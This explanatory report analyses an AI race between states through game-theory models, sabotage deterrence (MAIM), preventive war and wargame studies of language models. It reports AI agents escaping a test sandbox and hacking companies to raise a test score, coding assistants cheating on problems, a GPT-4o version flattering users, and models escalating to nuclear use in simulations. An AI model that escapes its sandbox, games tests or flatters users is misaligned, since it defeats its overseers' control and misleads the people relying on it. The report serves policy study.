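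It is often impossible to tell whether an AI system is meant for defence or attack. A model that finds flaws in a government's own networks for repair can also find flaws in another government's networks. Outsiders can count missiles, but they can't inspect the private code, data and computing clusters where much of the progress in AI takes place.

Whether a security dilemma ends in a race depends on how much each state expects to gain by hurrying and on what it thinks could go wrong.

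### A model with two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reduce the problem to a game between two identical countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. It can develop AGI at a baseline pace, or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risks. Exactly one country gets AGI first. The outcome depends on four quantities:

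- A is the payoff to the country that is first, including what it gains from using AGI.
- B is the payoff to the country that is second and adopts AGI later.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still wins against one that accelerates. It is below one half.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates, for example because someone loses control of the AGI or uses it to make weapons.

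If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain of 0.5 − x. Being first is worth A − B more than being second, so accelerating alone brings an expected benefit of (0.5 − x)(A − B). It also brings a loss of c.

When the reward is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither did. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect likewise does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if both stayed silent.

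When c is larger than the reward, the game becomes a coordination game. Neither country wants to accelerate if the other holds back, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country whose rival is accelerating does better by keeping up.

Suppose that A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. The reward for accelerating is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

| One country | Its rival | Its payoff if c = 1 | Its payoff if c = 2 |
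|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates | Holds back | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Holds back | Accelerates | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 5 | 4 |

With c = 1, a country gains 0.6 by accelerating while the other holds back, so both accelerate and end up with 5 each instead of 6. With c = 2, it would lose 0.4 by doing so, and restraint can last.

Even then, each country has to trust the other. If c = 2, holding back gains a country 0.4 when its rival also holds back, but loses it 1.6 when the rival accelerates. It should therefore hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will. At c = 4, this threshold falls to 40 percent. Fear of a catastrophe therefore makes restraint possible and also reduces the trust it requires.

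### Many rounds instead of one

Governments can revise their plans every year, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries invest in successive rounds until AGI arrives. In each round there is a chance p that it does not arrive, and both countries then collect a smaller interim return, such as income from ordinary AI products. Call this return C if both hold back, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country keeps to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when

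((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With the earlier numbers and c = 1, the square bracket equals 0.6. If the interim gain from restraint, C − F, is 0.1, restraint holds at p = 0.9, where the left side is about 0.07, but fails at p = 0.5, where it is 0.6. Restraint fails once the chance that AGI arrives in a given round exceeds about 14 percent. On these assumptions, an agreement is easiest to keep while AGI seems far off and could collapse as AGI gets closer.

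The assumption that restraint brings an interim gain is doubtful, however. Restraint might be more profitable in the short run if hasty development caused expensive accidents, but companies usually hurry because new products earn money. If accelerating brought in 0.1 more per round instead of 0.1 less, restraint would fail at every value of p when c = 1. When c = 2, it would hold only if p were below 0.8. Restraint would then be harder if AGI were distant, because a longer wait means more rounds of lost income.

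The threat of punishment can make an agreement hold even without an interim gain. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", under which both countries hold back until one accelerates, and both then accelerate for good. With no interim returns, c = 1 and p = 0.5, a country that cheats has a 50 percent chance that AGI arrives in that round, worth 6.6 to it, and a 50 percent chance of a permanent race, worth 5. The average is 5.8, less than the 6 it would get by keeping the agreement. The threat works only if the rival notices the cheating before AGI arrives, so a round is in effect the time it takes to detect a violation and respond. The rule is also harsh for a technology so hard to observe, because a single false alarm would start the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

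### What the assumptions leave out

In the model, both countries agree about the risks, but real governments may not. If the United States put c at 1 and China put it at 2, the United States would accelerate whatever China did. China would expect this and accelerate too. One government that takes the danger lightly can therefore start a race that the other wanted to avoid. There are some signs that the two governments differ in this way. The 2026 blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, mentions that Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" risks in a recent speech, though a speech is weak evidence of what a government would do. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals people intended.

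The countries in the example are also equally strong, and the temptation to accelerate is greatest when the contest is close. A state that is far ahead or far behind has less reason to accelerate because doing so would hardly change its chance of winning. If accelerating added only 5 percentage points to that chance instead of 20, the reward would be 0.4, and c = 1 would be enough for restraint.

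Another assumption is that c stays the same whether one country accelerates or both do. The second country to accelerate then adds no danger, so a country always does better by keeping up with an accelerating rival. If each accelerating country instead added 2 to c, a country whose rival was accelerating would get 2.4 by holding back and only 2 by accelerating too, so it would hold back whatever the rival did. The real effect of a second accelerating country is probably somewhere between these two cases. Two reckless programmes could each cause an accident, but if the first accident were bad enough, a second would add little harm.

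Finally, the model assumes that AGI is certain to arrive and that one country will clearly get it first. If the loser could copy the winner quickly, B would be closer to A. Raising B from 2 to 6 halves the reward for accelerating, to 0.8, so restraint would be possible even at c = 1. A country that doubts a lead in AGI would last therefore has less reason to race for one.

In this model, a state that holds back still builds AGI, but more carefully. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers an agreement not to build superintelligence at all. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm of a catastrophe and q the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. Building alone is worthwhile only if (1 − q)W > qD, which means q < W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. Above that, neither side wants to build as long as the other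 doesn't. According to the post, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

The post replies to Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear deterrence offers no precedent for such an agreement. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but in the safety campaigners' own view, building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so the victim of a secret project could not retaliate. The post correctly answers that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose. However, the worse a defeat would be, the surer each side must be that the other will hold back before it does so itself. One reader noted that a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might put a very high value on W, which would raise the threshold.

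### Sabotage, safety and what rivals know

States can also try to slow each other down. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, models the United States and China as rivals that can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in the basic version both sides end up choosing sabotage. Adding wonder weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes competition fiercer. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when Root includes risks that accumulate and threaten everyone, such as misuse or misalignment.

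In both RAND models, shared danger is the main reason to cooperate. Repeated interaction can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model but increases instability in Root's, so time alone may not lead rivals to trust each other. Sabotage occurs in Root's basic game, which fits poorly with the hope of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) that the threat of sabotage will deter states from bidding for dominance.

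An older model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), covers safety in more detail. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters more to winning than reducing safety does.

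Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. With μ = 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
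| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages come from invented inputs, so only the pattern matters. Less enmity makes disaster less likely, and in these results more teams make it more likely. Surprisingly, information can also be harmful. A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has no particular reason to think a small cut would decide the race. But when enmity is low and cutting corners strongly affects who wins, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own.

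This result seems to conflict with the RAND models, in which countries need information before they can trust each other, but the two involve different kinds of information. A country is more likely to hold back if it knows that a rival is keeping its safety promises, and more likely to rush if it knows that the rival is only weeks behind. The most useful inspection regime would show whether a rival is keeping its promises without revealing its progress, though it might be hard to design.

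### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps argues for a quick transition to AGI because she thinks the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got or how they would react. Similar uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, including those in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker transition would shorten this period, provided that governments could track it through published test results, the size of training runs and the computing power in use.

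Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. It could estimate how sanctions would hurt the country imposing them, or warn a leader that a rival would see a military exercise as preparation for war. Governments and companies could run separate systems but agree on common formats for their assumptions and results, so that rivals would at least have similar forecasts of how a crisis would develop. She concedes that such systems might repeat each other's mistakes, and that a country that became more open while its rival stayed secretive could lose out.

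In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed is the danger because competitors save time by cutting corners. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if other companies do. In 2025, outside testers typically got a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Better procedures could explain part of this change, but Brundage reasons that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding assistants from several companies cheated on programming problems.

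His evidence comes from companies competing for customers. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that competition caused the change, but it does show how the pressure works in practice. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a later, more alarming incident. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause training. Hurry may not have caused the escape, but the pause shows that a leading company will stop, at least briefly, after a serious enough scare.

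Kreps and Brundage are partly worried about different things. Kreps worries about wars that begin in misunderstanding, and Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information doesn't refute her, because their model doesn't include war. But her argument requires the race to be both fast and visible, and competition makes it less visible. While OpenAI kept its Navier–Stokes model private, even an attentive foreign government would have had an outdated picture of the most advanced AI. Her argument also depends on how far away AGI is. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period of ambiguity to shorten. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, going faster would shorten that period very little and leave less time to make the systems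 safe.

### Three ways to lose

In their October 2026 paper on the "triple risk" of an AI race, Rendall and colleagues side with Brundage. The three risks are that the United States might lose the race, that the race might start a war, and that people might lose control of a superintelligence. They consider loss of control the gravest because it could threaten human survival whichever country won. A race would leave less time for alignment research, discourage rivals from working on it together, and keep the public uninformed about the risks.

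Under the "unilateralist's curse", when many groups are able to take a dangerous step, the least cautious of them decides whether it happens. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The count is old, and most of those projects could not have paid for today's largest training runs, so the number of groups that matter is probably much smaller.

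The risk of losing is a weaker argument against racing than it seems, because a country that doesn't race can lose too. The argument is stronger if the rival is not yet racing. In the RAND model, two countries have even odds if both keep to the baseline pace or if both accelerate. If the United States accelerated and provoked China to do the same, this would not change either side's odds but would add the shared cost c. The case for American acceleration therefore depends heavily on whether China is already racing.

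### Are the United States and China racing?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the race for nuclear weapons, and the Chinese government does not, at least in public, talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of these actors work in the technology industry, which gains if fear of China leads to lighter regulation.

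American politicians and advisers often describe AI as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bomb. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the US government has not always acted as if it were in a race, and has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports.

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. He writes that only money and physical limits constrain either race, and that there is little sign of an arms control agreement.

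The dispute is partly about what counts as a race. The United States and China are clearly competing over AI chips, models and military uses, but in the RAND model, racing means giving up safety in order to reach AGI sooner. The evidence that the leading American companies are racing in this sense is good, while the evidence is mixed for the US government and thin for China's. Abraham and colleagues, like CNAS, see signs that China may put wide adoption ahead of building the most advanced model. Public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme, though, and Rendall and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that America is racing, and this security dilemma can arise even if the belief is false.

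### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 names, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the letter asks for mechanisms that would allow a slowdown later, and does not ask anyone to slow down now. If the RAND models are right, that order is sensible, because rivals can't coordinate until they can check on each other.

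Others wanted companies to act at once. In a September statement, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all the frontier laboratories to agree on a framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). Later that month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, a government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

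Critics, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected that a slowdown would help China. In the RAND model, a country does indeed fare worst if it holds back while its rival accelerates. But the November plan asks for much less than a halt. One wait of 60 to 90 days would use up part of the months-long American lead, though not necessarily all of it. If American companies waited before every major model, they could lose their lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down or ran short of chips.

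In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions why Amodei considers a Chinese lead so dangerous. Amodei does not show how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, or why models should matter more than factories, energy, alliances and engineers. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

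Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more concerned about who would be in charge. He agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race would suit the company in front. Altman and Musk, who run competing companies, nevertheless responded favourably to the September essay. This suggests that the proposal has some appeal beyond Anthropic, although responding this way required little of them. Karpf's objection is strongest against a private agreement among companies. A law would bind all of them, and a government can punish a company that cheats, but there is no comparable authority over the United States and China.

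Some RAND researchers would prefer to make the race less dangerous without relying on anyone to win it or slow it down. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AGI takes. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Such measures could also weaken the incentive to race, because a country that could withstand a rival's AGI would have less to fear from coming second. In the RAND model, this means a higher B and a smaller reward for accelerating. A government can also start building resilience without first trusting its rival, as it would have to for a pacing agreement.

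## How rivalry over AI could lead to war

A country that expected a rival's AGI to leave it defenceless might attack while it still could. Political scientists call this a preventive attack because its purpose is to stop a rival from becoming stronger. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller considers it the most relevant route from the AGI race to war. Rivalry could also lead to war by mistake if leaders misjudged a rival's strength or trusted a machine's mistaken assessment of a crisis.

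### Fighting before the balance shifts

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that expect the same outcome should both do better by agreeing to it without fighting. One reason they sometimes can't, according to James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, is that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. The promise may be sincere, but nothing holds the state to it once it is strong. A declining rival that foresees this may prefer to fight now.

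Suppose two states, one of them declining, dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state has an 80 percent chance of winning a war now. Winning would give it the prize for both periods, but fighting would cause it losses worth 0.2. Fighting now is therefore worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4.

If the declining state keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize now, worth 1. In the second period, its rival will concede only what the declining state could gain by fighting then. A later war would be over one period's prize and would cost 0.1.

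| Chance of winning a later war | Value of that war | Most that peace can offer | Value of war now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1.4 | Attack |
| 60 percent | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.4 | Peace is possible |

The declining state gains from war if it expects its later chance of winning to be below 50 percent. Even then, there are deals that both sides would prefer to war. If the rising state gave up the whole prize now and half of it later, the declining state would get 1.5 and the rising state 0.5. The rising state could expect only 0.2 from fighting if war also lowered its payoff by 0.2. But in the second period, the rising state could break its promise and keep everything, and its weakened rival could not stop it.

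The result also depends on the cost of war and on what leaders believe. If war now cost the declining state more than 0.6, the state would keep the peace even if it expected to be helpless later. This is why nuclear weapons make preventive war much less attractive. But a leader doesn't have to be certain that the balance will shift to choose war. Suppose the state's chance of winning will either fall to 10 percent or stay at 80. At the original costs, the state does better by attacking if it thinks a fall is more than about 43 percent likely, so a false belief about AGI could start a war as easily as a true one.

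Power between states usually shifts over decades. AGI could raise the risk of war if an intelligence explosion compressed such a shift into months, leaving little time to negotiate. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival's decisive advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, even though the threat from nuclear weapons was much easier to see than that from a superintelligence nobody has built.

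### Reasons to doubt that anyone would attack

Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also doubt that an attack would eliminate a rival's AI programme. Drawing on a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Building a data centre is legal and commercially useful, and it resembles what the attacker would be doing at home. A government would struggle to explain to its public why stopping a rival's data centre was worth risking nuclear war.

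Disbelief protects against preventive war while superintelligence seems remote, but this protection could weaken as AI improves. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

American progress towards AGI might give China more reason to spy than to attack. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China could follow closely behind the United States, steal what it can and then use AGI more effectively. An attack would destroy the research it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI that belonged to a private company, which would give them less reason to attack.

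Mueller, citing the same working paper by Burdette and Demelash, notes that a country with AGI might also strike to preserve its monopoly. It would have less reason than its rivals to fear decline, but its new capabilities might lead it to expect fewer losses from an attack.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of preventive sabotage could keep the peace. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, each major power expects its rivals to disable any AI project that seems likely to give it control over them, so none attempts one. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which neither Cold War superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Rivals would have a reason to intervene even if they expected the builder to keep control of its superintelligence, because the builder could then dominate them. If it lost control,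 everyone would be in danger, including the builder.

They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and learn how its project works.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the model or its training data, or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy those sites.
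5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, or widens the conflict in other ways.

They expect the lower rungs to be enough, because a training run depends on software, cooling, electricity and people, all of which an attacker can reach. Defence would be difficult because a data centre above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, while one deep underground could take three to five times as long to build and raise the cost of the whole project to several hundred billion dollars. The underground centre would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

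Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers, but they don't expect it to remain stable by itself. Governments would have to agree on what each rung of the escalation ladder means, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend that governments develop better cyberweapons so that they don't need missiles, put large data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, whom threats of sabotage might not deter.

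Two further conditions are harder to meet. Rivals must be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service, which probably requires inspections, and they must stay vulnerable to one another. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 for a similar reason. Hendrycks and colleagues want an understanding that nobody will fortify the largest data centres. They see the stand-off as temporary and as a way to press governments to accept inspections and perhaps shared off-switches.

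### The objections to MAIM

Mazarr objects that AI progress has no obvious threshold at which to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's programme would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other so nervously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Secrecy also undermines sabotage as a deterrent. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as an advantage because it hides the attacker. But sabotage deters a state only if the state knows why its project failed, and many of the easiest attacks work only if it doesn't know. A state could also mistake an ordinary bug for sabotage and retaliate.

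Critics also question whether sabotage is feasible. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. The number of targets may overstate the difficulty, since an attacker would need to stop only the most advanced project, and AI computing is concentrated in large data centres. However, destroying one site gains little time if the developer has copies of the model elsewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, therefore expect deterrence to slow AI progress but not to stop it permanently. They still think it deserves serious consideration if there is good evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is imminent.

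Their main worry is escalation. They consider it dangerously unstable if developers learn to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, so that only missile strikes remain as a threat. Even a minor attack could carry a large expected loss for the attacker. For example, if an attacker loses only 0.01 directly from a cyberattack but has a 5 percent chance of starting a war in which it loses 20, its expected loss is about 1, the value of the whole prize for one period in the earlier example.

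Mazarr adds that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Mutual assured destruction discouraged a first strike because the victim could always retaliate, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first. This difference seems the most serious weakness in the proposal, because a government that relies on MAIM has to act before its rival's project succeeds, while a nuclear power that can retaliate can wait in a crisis.

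### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues sorts the ways to avert a preventive attack into three approaches, each with its own difficulty.

- **Protect and preempt.** A state can hide, harden, defend or duplicate its AI facilities, or weaken the attacker's forces first. Most of the cost comes at the start, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. If an attack is cheap enough, even a small chance of success may justify it.
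- **Threaten and respond.** A state can promise retaliation. This is credible against a large missile attack, but less so against a small cyberattack whose author is uncertain. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI may not deter a country that is already losing the race, since it has less to lose.
- **Reassure and reward.** A state can make peace more appealing by sharing technology or being open about its plans. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a country that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. Promises to share can also lack credibility, which is the problem that Fearon identified.

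The approaches can conflict, because a state can't make its data centres both safe from attack and vulnerable enough to reassure a rival. Mueller therefore favours measures with few such drawbacks, like spare capacity and better ways to identify an attacker. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. The US government has limited control over such claims, because companies attract investment by making dramatic predictions.

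Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy prioritises protection. It draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and aims to keep leaders' options open. Mazarr would add a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. He admits that the two governments don't trust each other enough for promises alone to work.

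These proposals differ from MAIM mainly over vulnerability, and the better choice depends on how suddenly AGI changes the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to advance unevenly across fields, so no single moment would force a rival to choose between attack and submission. In that case, resilience is clearly safer. If one country could gain a decisive lead within months, well-protected data centres would leave its rivals with fewer ways to stop it without a large-scale attack. In either case, resilience also helps against terrorists, criminals and accidents.

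### Taiwan's chips

Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of those that train leading AI models. China claims the island as its territory, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

If Chinese leaders came to believe that American AI threatened their survival, they could try to slow it down by blockading Taiwan, interrupting the supply of chips without a strike on American soil. Export controls could make a blockade more tempting, because China has less to lose from the interruption if it can't buy the best chips anyway. American leaders might see Taiwan's chip factories as a reason to intervene. But war would be a poor way for China to acquire chips, since the factories are fragile and depend on foreign equipment, materials and engineers.

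Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home. This would limit the damage from a blockade, but it could also lead Beijing to doubt that Washington would fight for Taiwan. Even in a war that began for other reasons, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces, as Mueller notes in Kreps and colleagues.

### Misjudging a rival's strength

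Fearon's 1995 article also explains how war can result when two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose they dispute something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by going to war, whoever won. If both think the odds are even, each expects to gain 0.4 by fighting, and they can find a division that suits both. If each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 0.6, and no division can give both that much.

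AI could make such disagreements more common, because outsiders can't count it as they can count missiles and, as Rendall and colleagues point out, tests of its abilities are imprecise. A state could also enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already hacked its systems. The rival couldn't easily warn it, because revealing the hack would allow the state to repair the damage. AI-generated propaganda and forged evidence, possibly from a third country, could add to the confusion.

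Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that leaders choose to go to war, even if they choose badly, rather than starting wars by accident. On this view, AI is less likely to cause a war through a malfunction alone than by giving leaders a false picture of their choices, or too little time to question it.

### Faster decisions and nuclear command

Rendall and colleagues expect that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Leaders could rely too heavily on an AI system if they didn't recognise that it might overlook something people grasp intuitively, or that an enemy might manipulate it. Having a human make the decision offers limited protection if the information behind it is wrong.

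The same problem applies to nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form that people will decide whether to use them (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*). These commitments still allow AI to interpret warnings, summarise intelligence and propose responses. A president with a few minutes to decide may have little choice but to trust the AI's summary.

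Some governments might still want to automate a nuclear launch. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to help ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think automation could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, which may fear that an enemy could destroy their leadership before it could order a launch. An automatic threat can also be more believable because nobody can lose their nerve and call it off, but this also means that nobody can stop a launch after a false alarm.

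### Language models as leaders in a crisis

Researchers have tried to learn how AI might behave in a crisis by giving language models the role of leaders or advisers. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) simulated eight countries, all run by the same model. On each of 14 days, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The study tested five models this way, all now several generations old. All five showed some escalation, often without warning, and tended to start arms races, but they rarely launched nuclear attacks.

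Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Asking it to think about ways to calm the situation reduced its average escalation score by 57 percent, and making its output less random reduced it by 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such systems are premature. But their results also suggest that if a short instruction can reduce escalation this much, a different one might increase it. They didn't measure whether the countries still achieved their aims when they escalated less.

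*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used stronger models and a more detailed crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited military targets, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent step back only 25 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when there was no deadline, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline.

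All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Players reached it three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, while GPT-5.2 twice chose a less extreme action that a rule simulating accidents turned into all-out war. Payne also found preventive reasoning in every game about a rising and a declining power. This is weak support for Fearon's theory, because the models had been told that their opportunity might not come again. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour.

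The language a model reasons in can also affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. The instructions demanded victory and didn't mention morality or civilians. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a nuclear strike in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Five other models did so in most runs, regardless of language.

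In the largest of these tests, Jensen and colleagues put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models in thousands of variations, asked each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real strategies.

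GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results:

| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose or reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power through a crisis lasting many turns | 64 percent of its games |
| Touchent | Choose the last move in a game that a nuclear launch is certain to win | 93 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the situation and language |
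| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Less than 2 percent of answers |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a model has more chances to use nuclear weapons in a long game than in a single question. Even so, the range is too wide to support any general claim that language models are warlike or restrained. A model's recommendations depend heavily on the rules, the goal and the choices it receives.

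None of the three studies included human players for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. Their own test also left out sensible responses such as consulting allies or asking for more information.

The most useful finding of one study for a government may be that a model's advice on escalation was inconsistent. Asked the same question five times, the model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack at least once and something less extreme at least once. An adviser who consulted such a system only once could not know that its next answer might be very different.

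## Armed groups, seizures of power and loss of human control

James Fearon doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power disarm another. He expects its worst effects on security to come from individuals and small groups, who could use it to make weapons of mass destruction or spread distrust through whole societies. AGI might also help a few people inside a government or company seize power, and its makers might lose control of it. All of these dangers could arise without a hostile state, although a race between states could make each one worse.

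### Mass-casualty weapons in more hands

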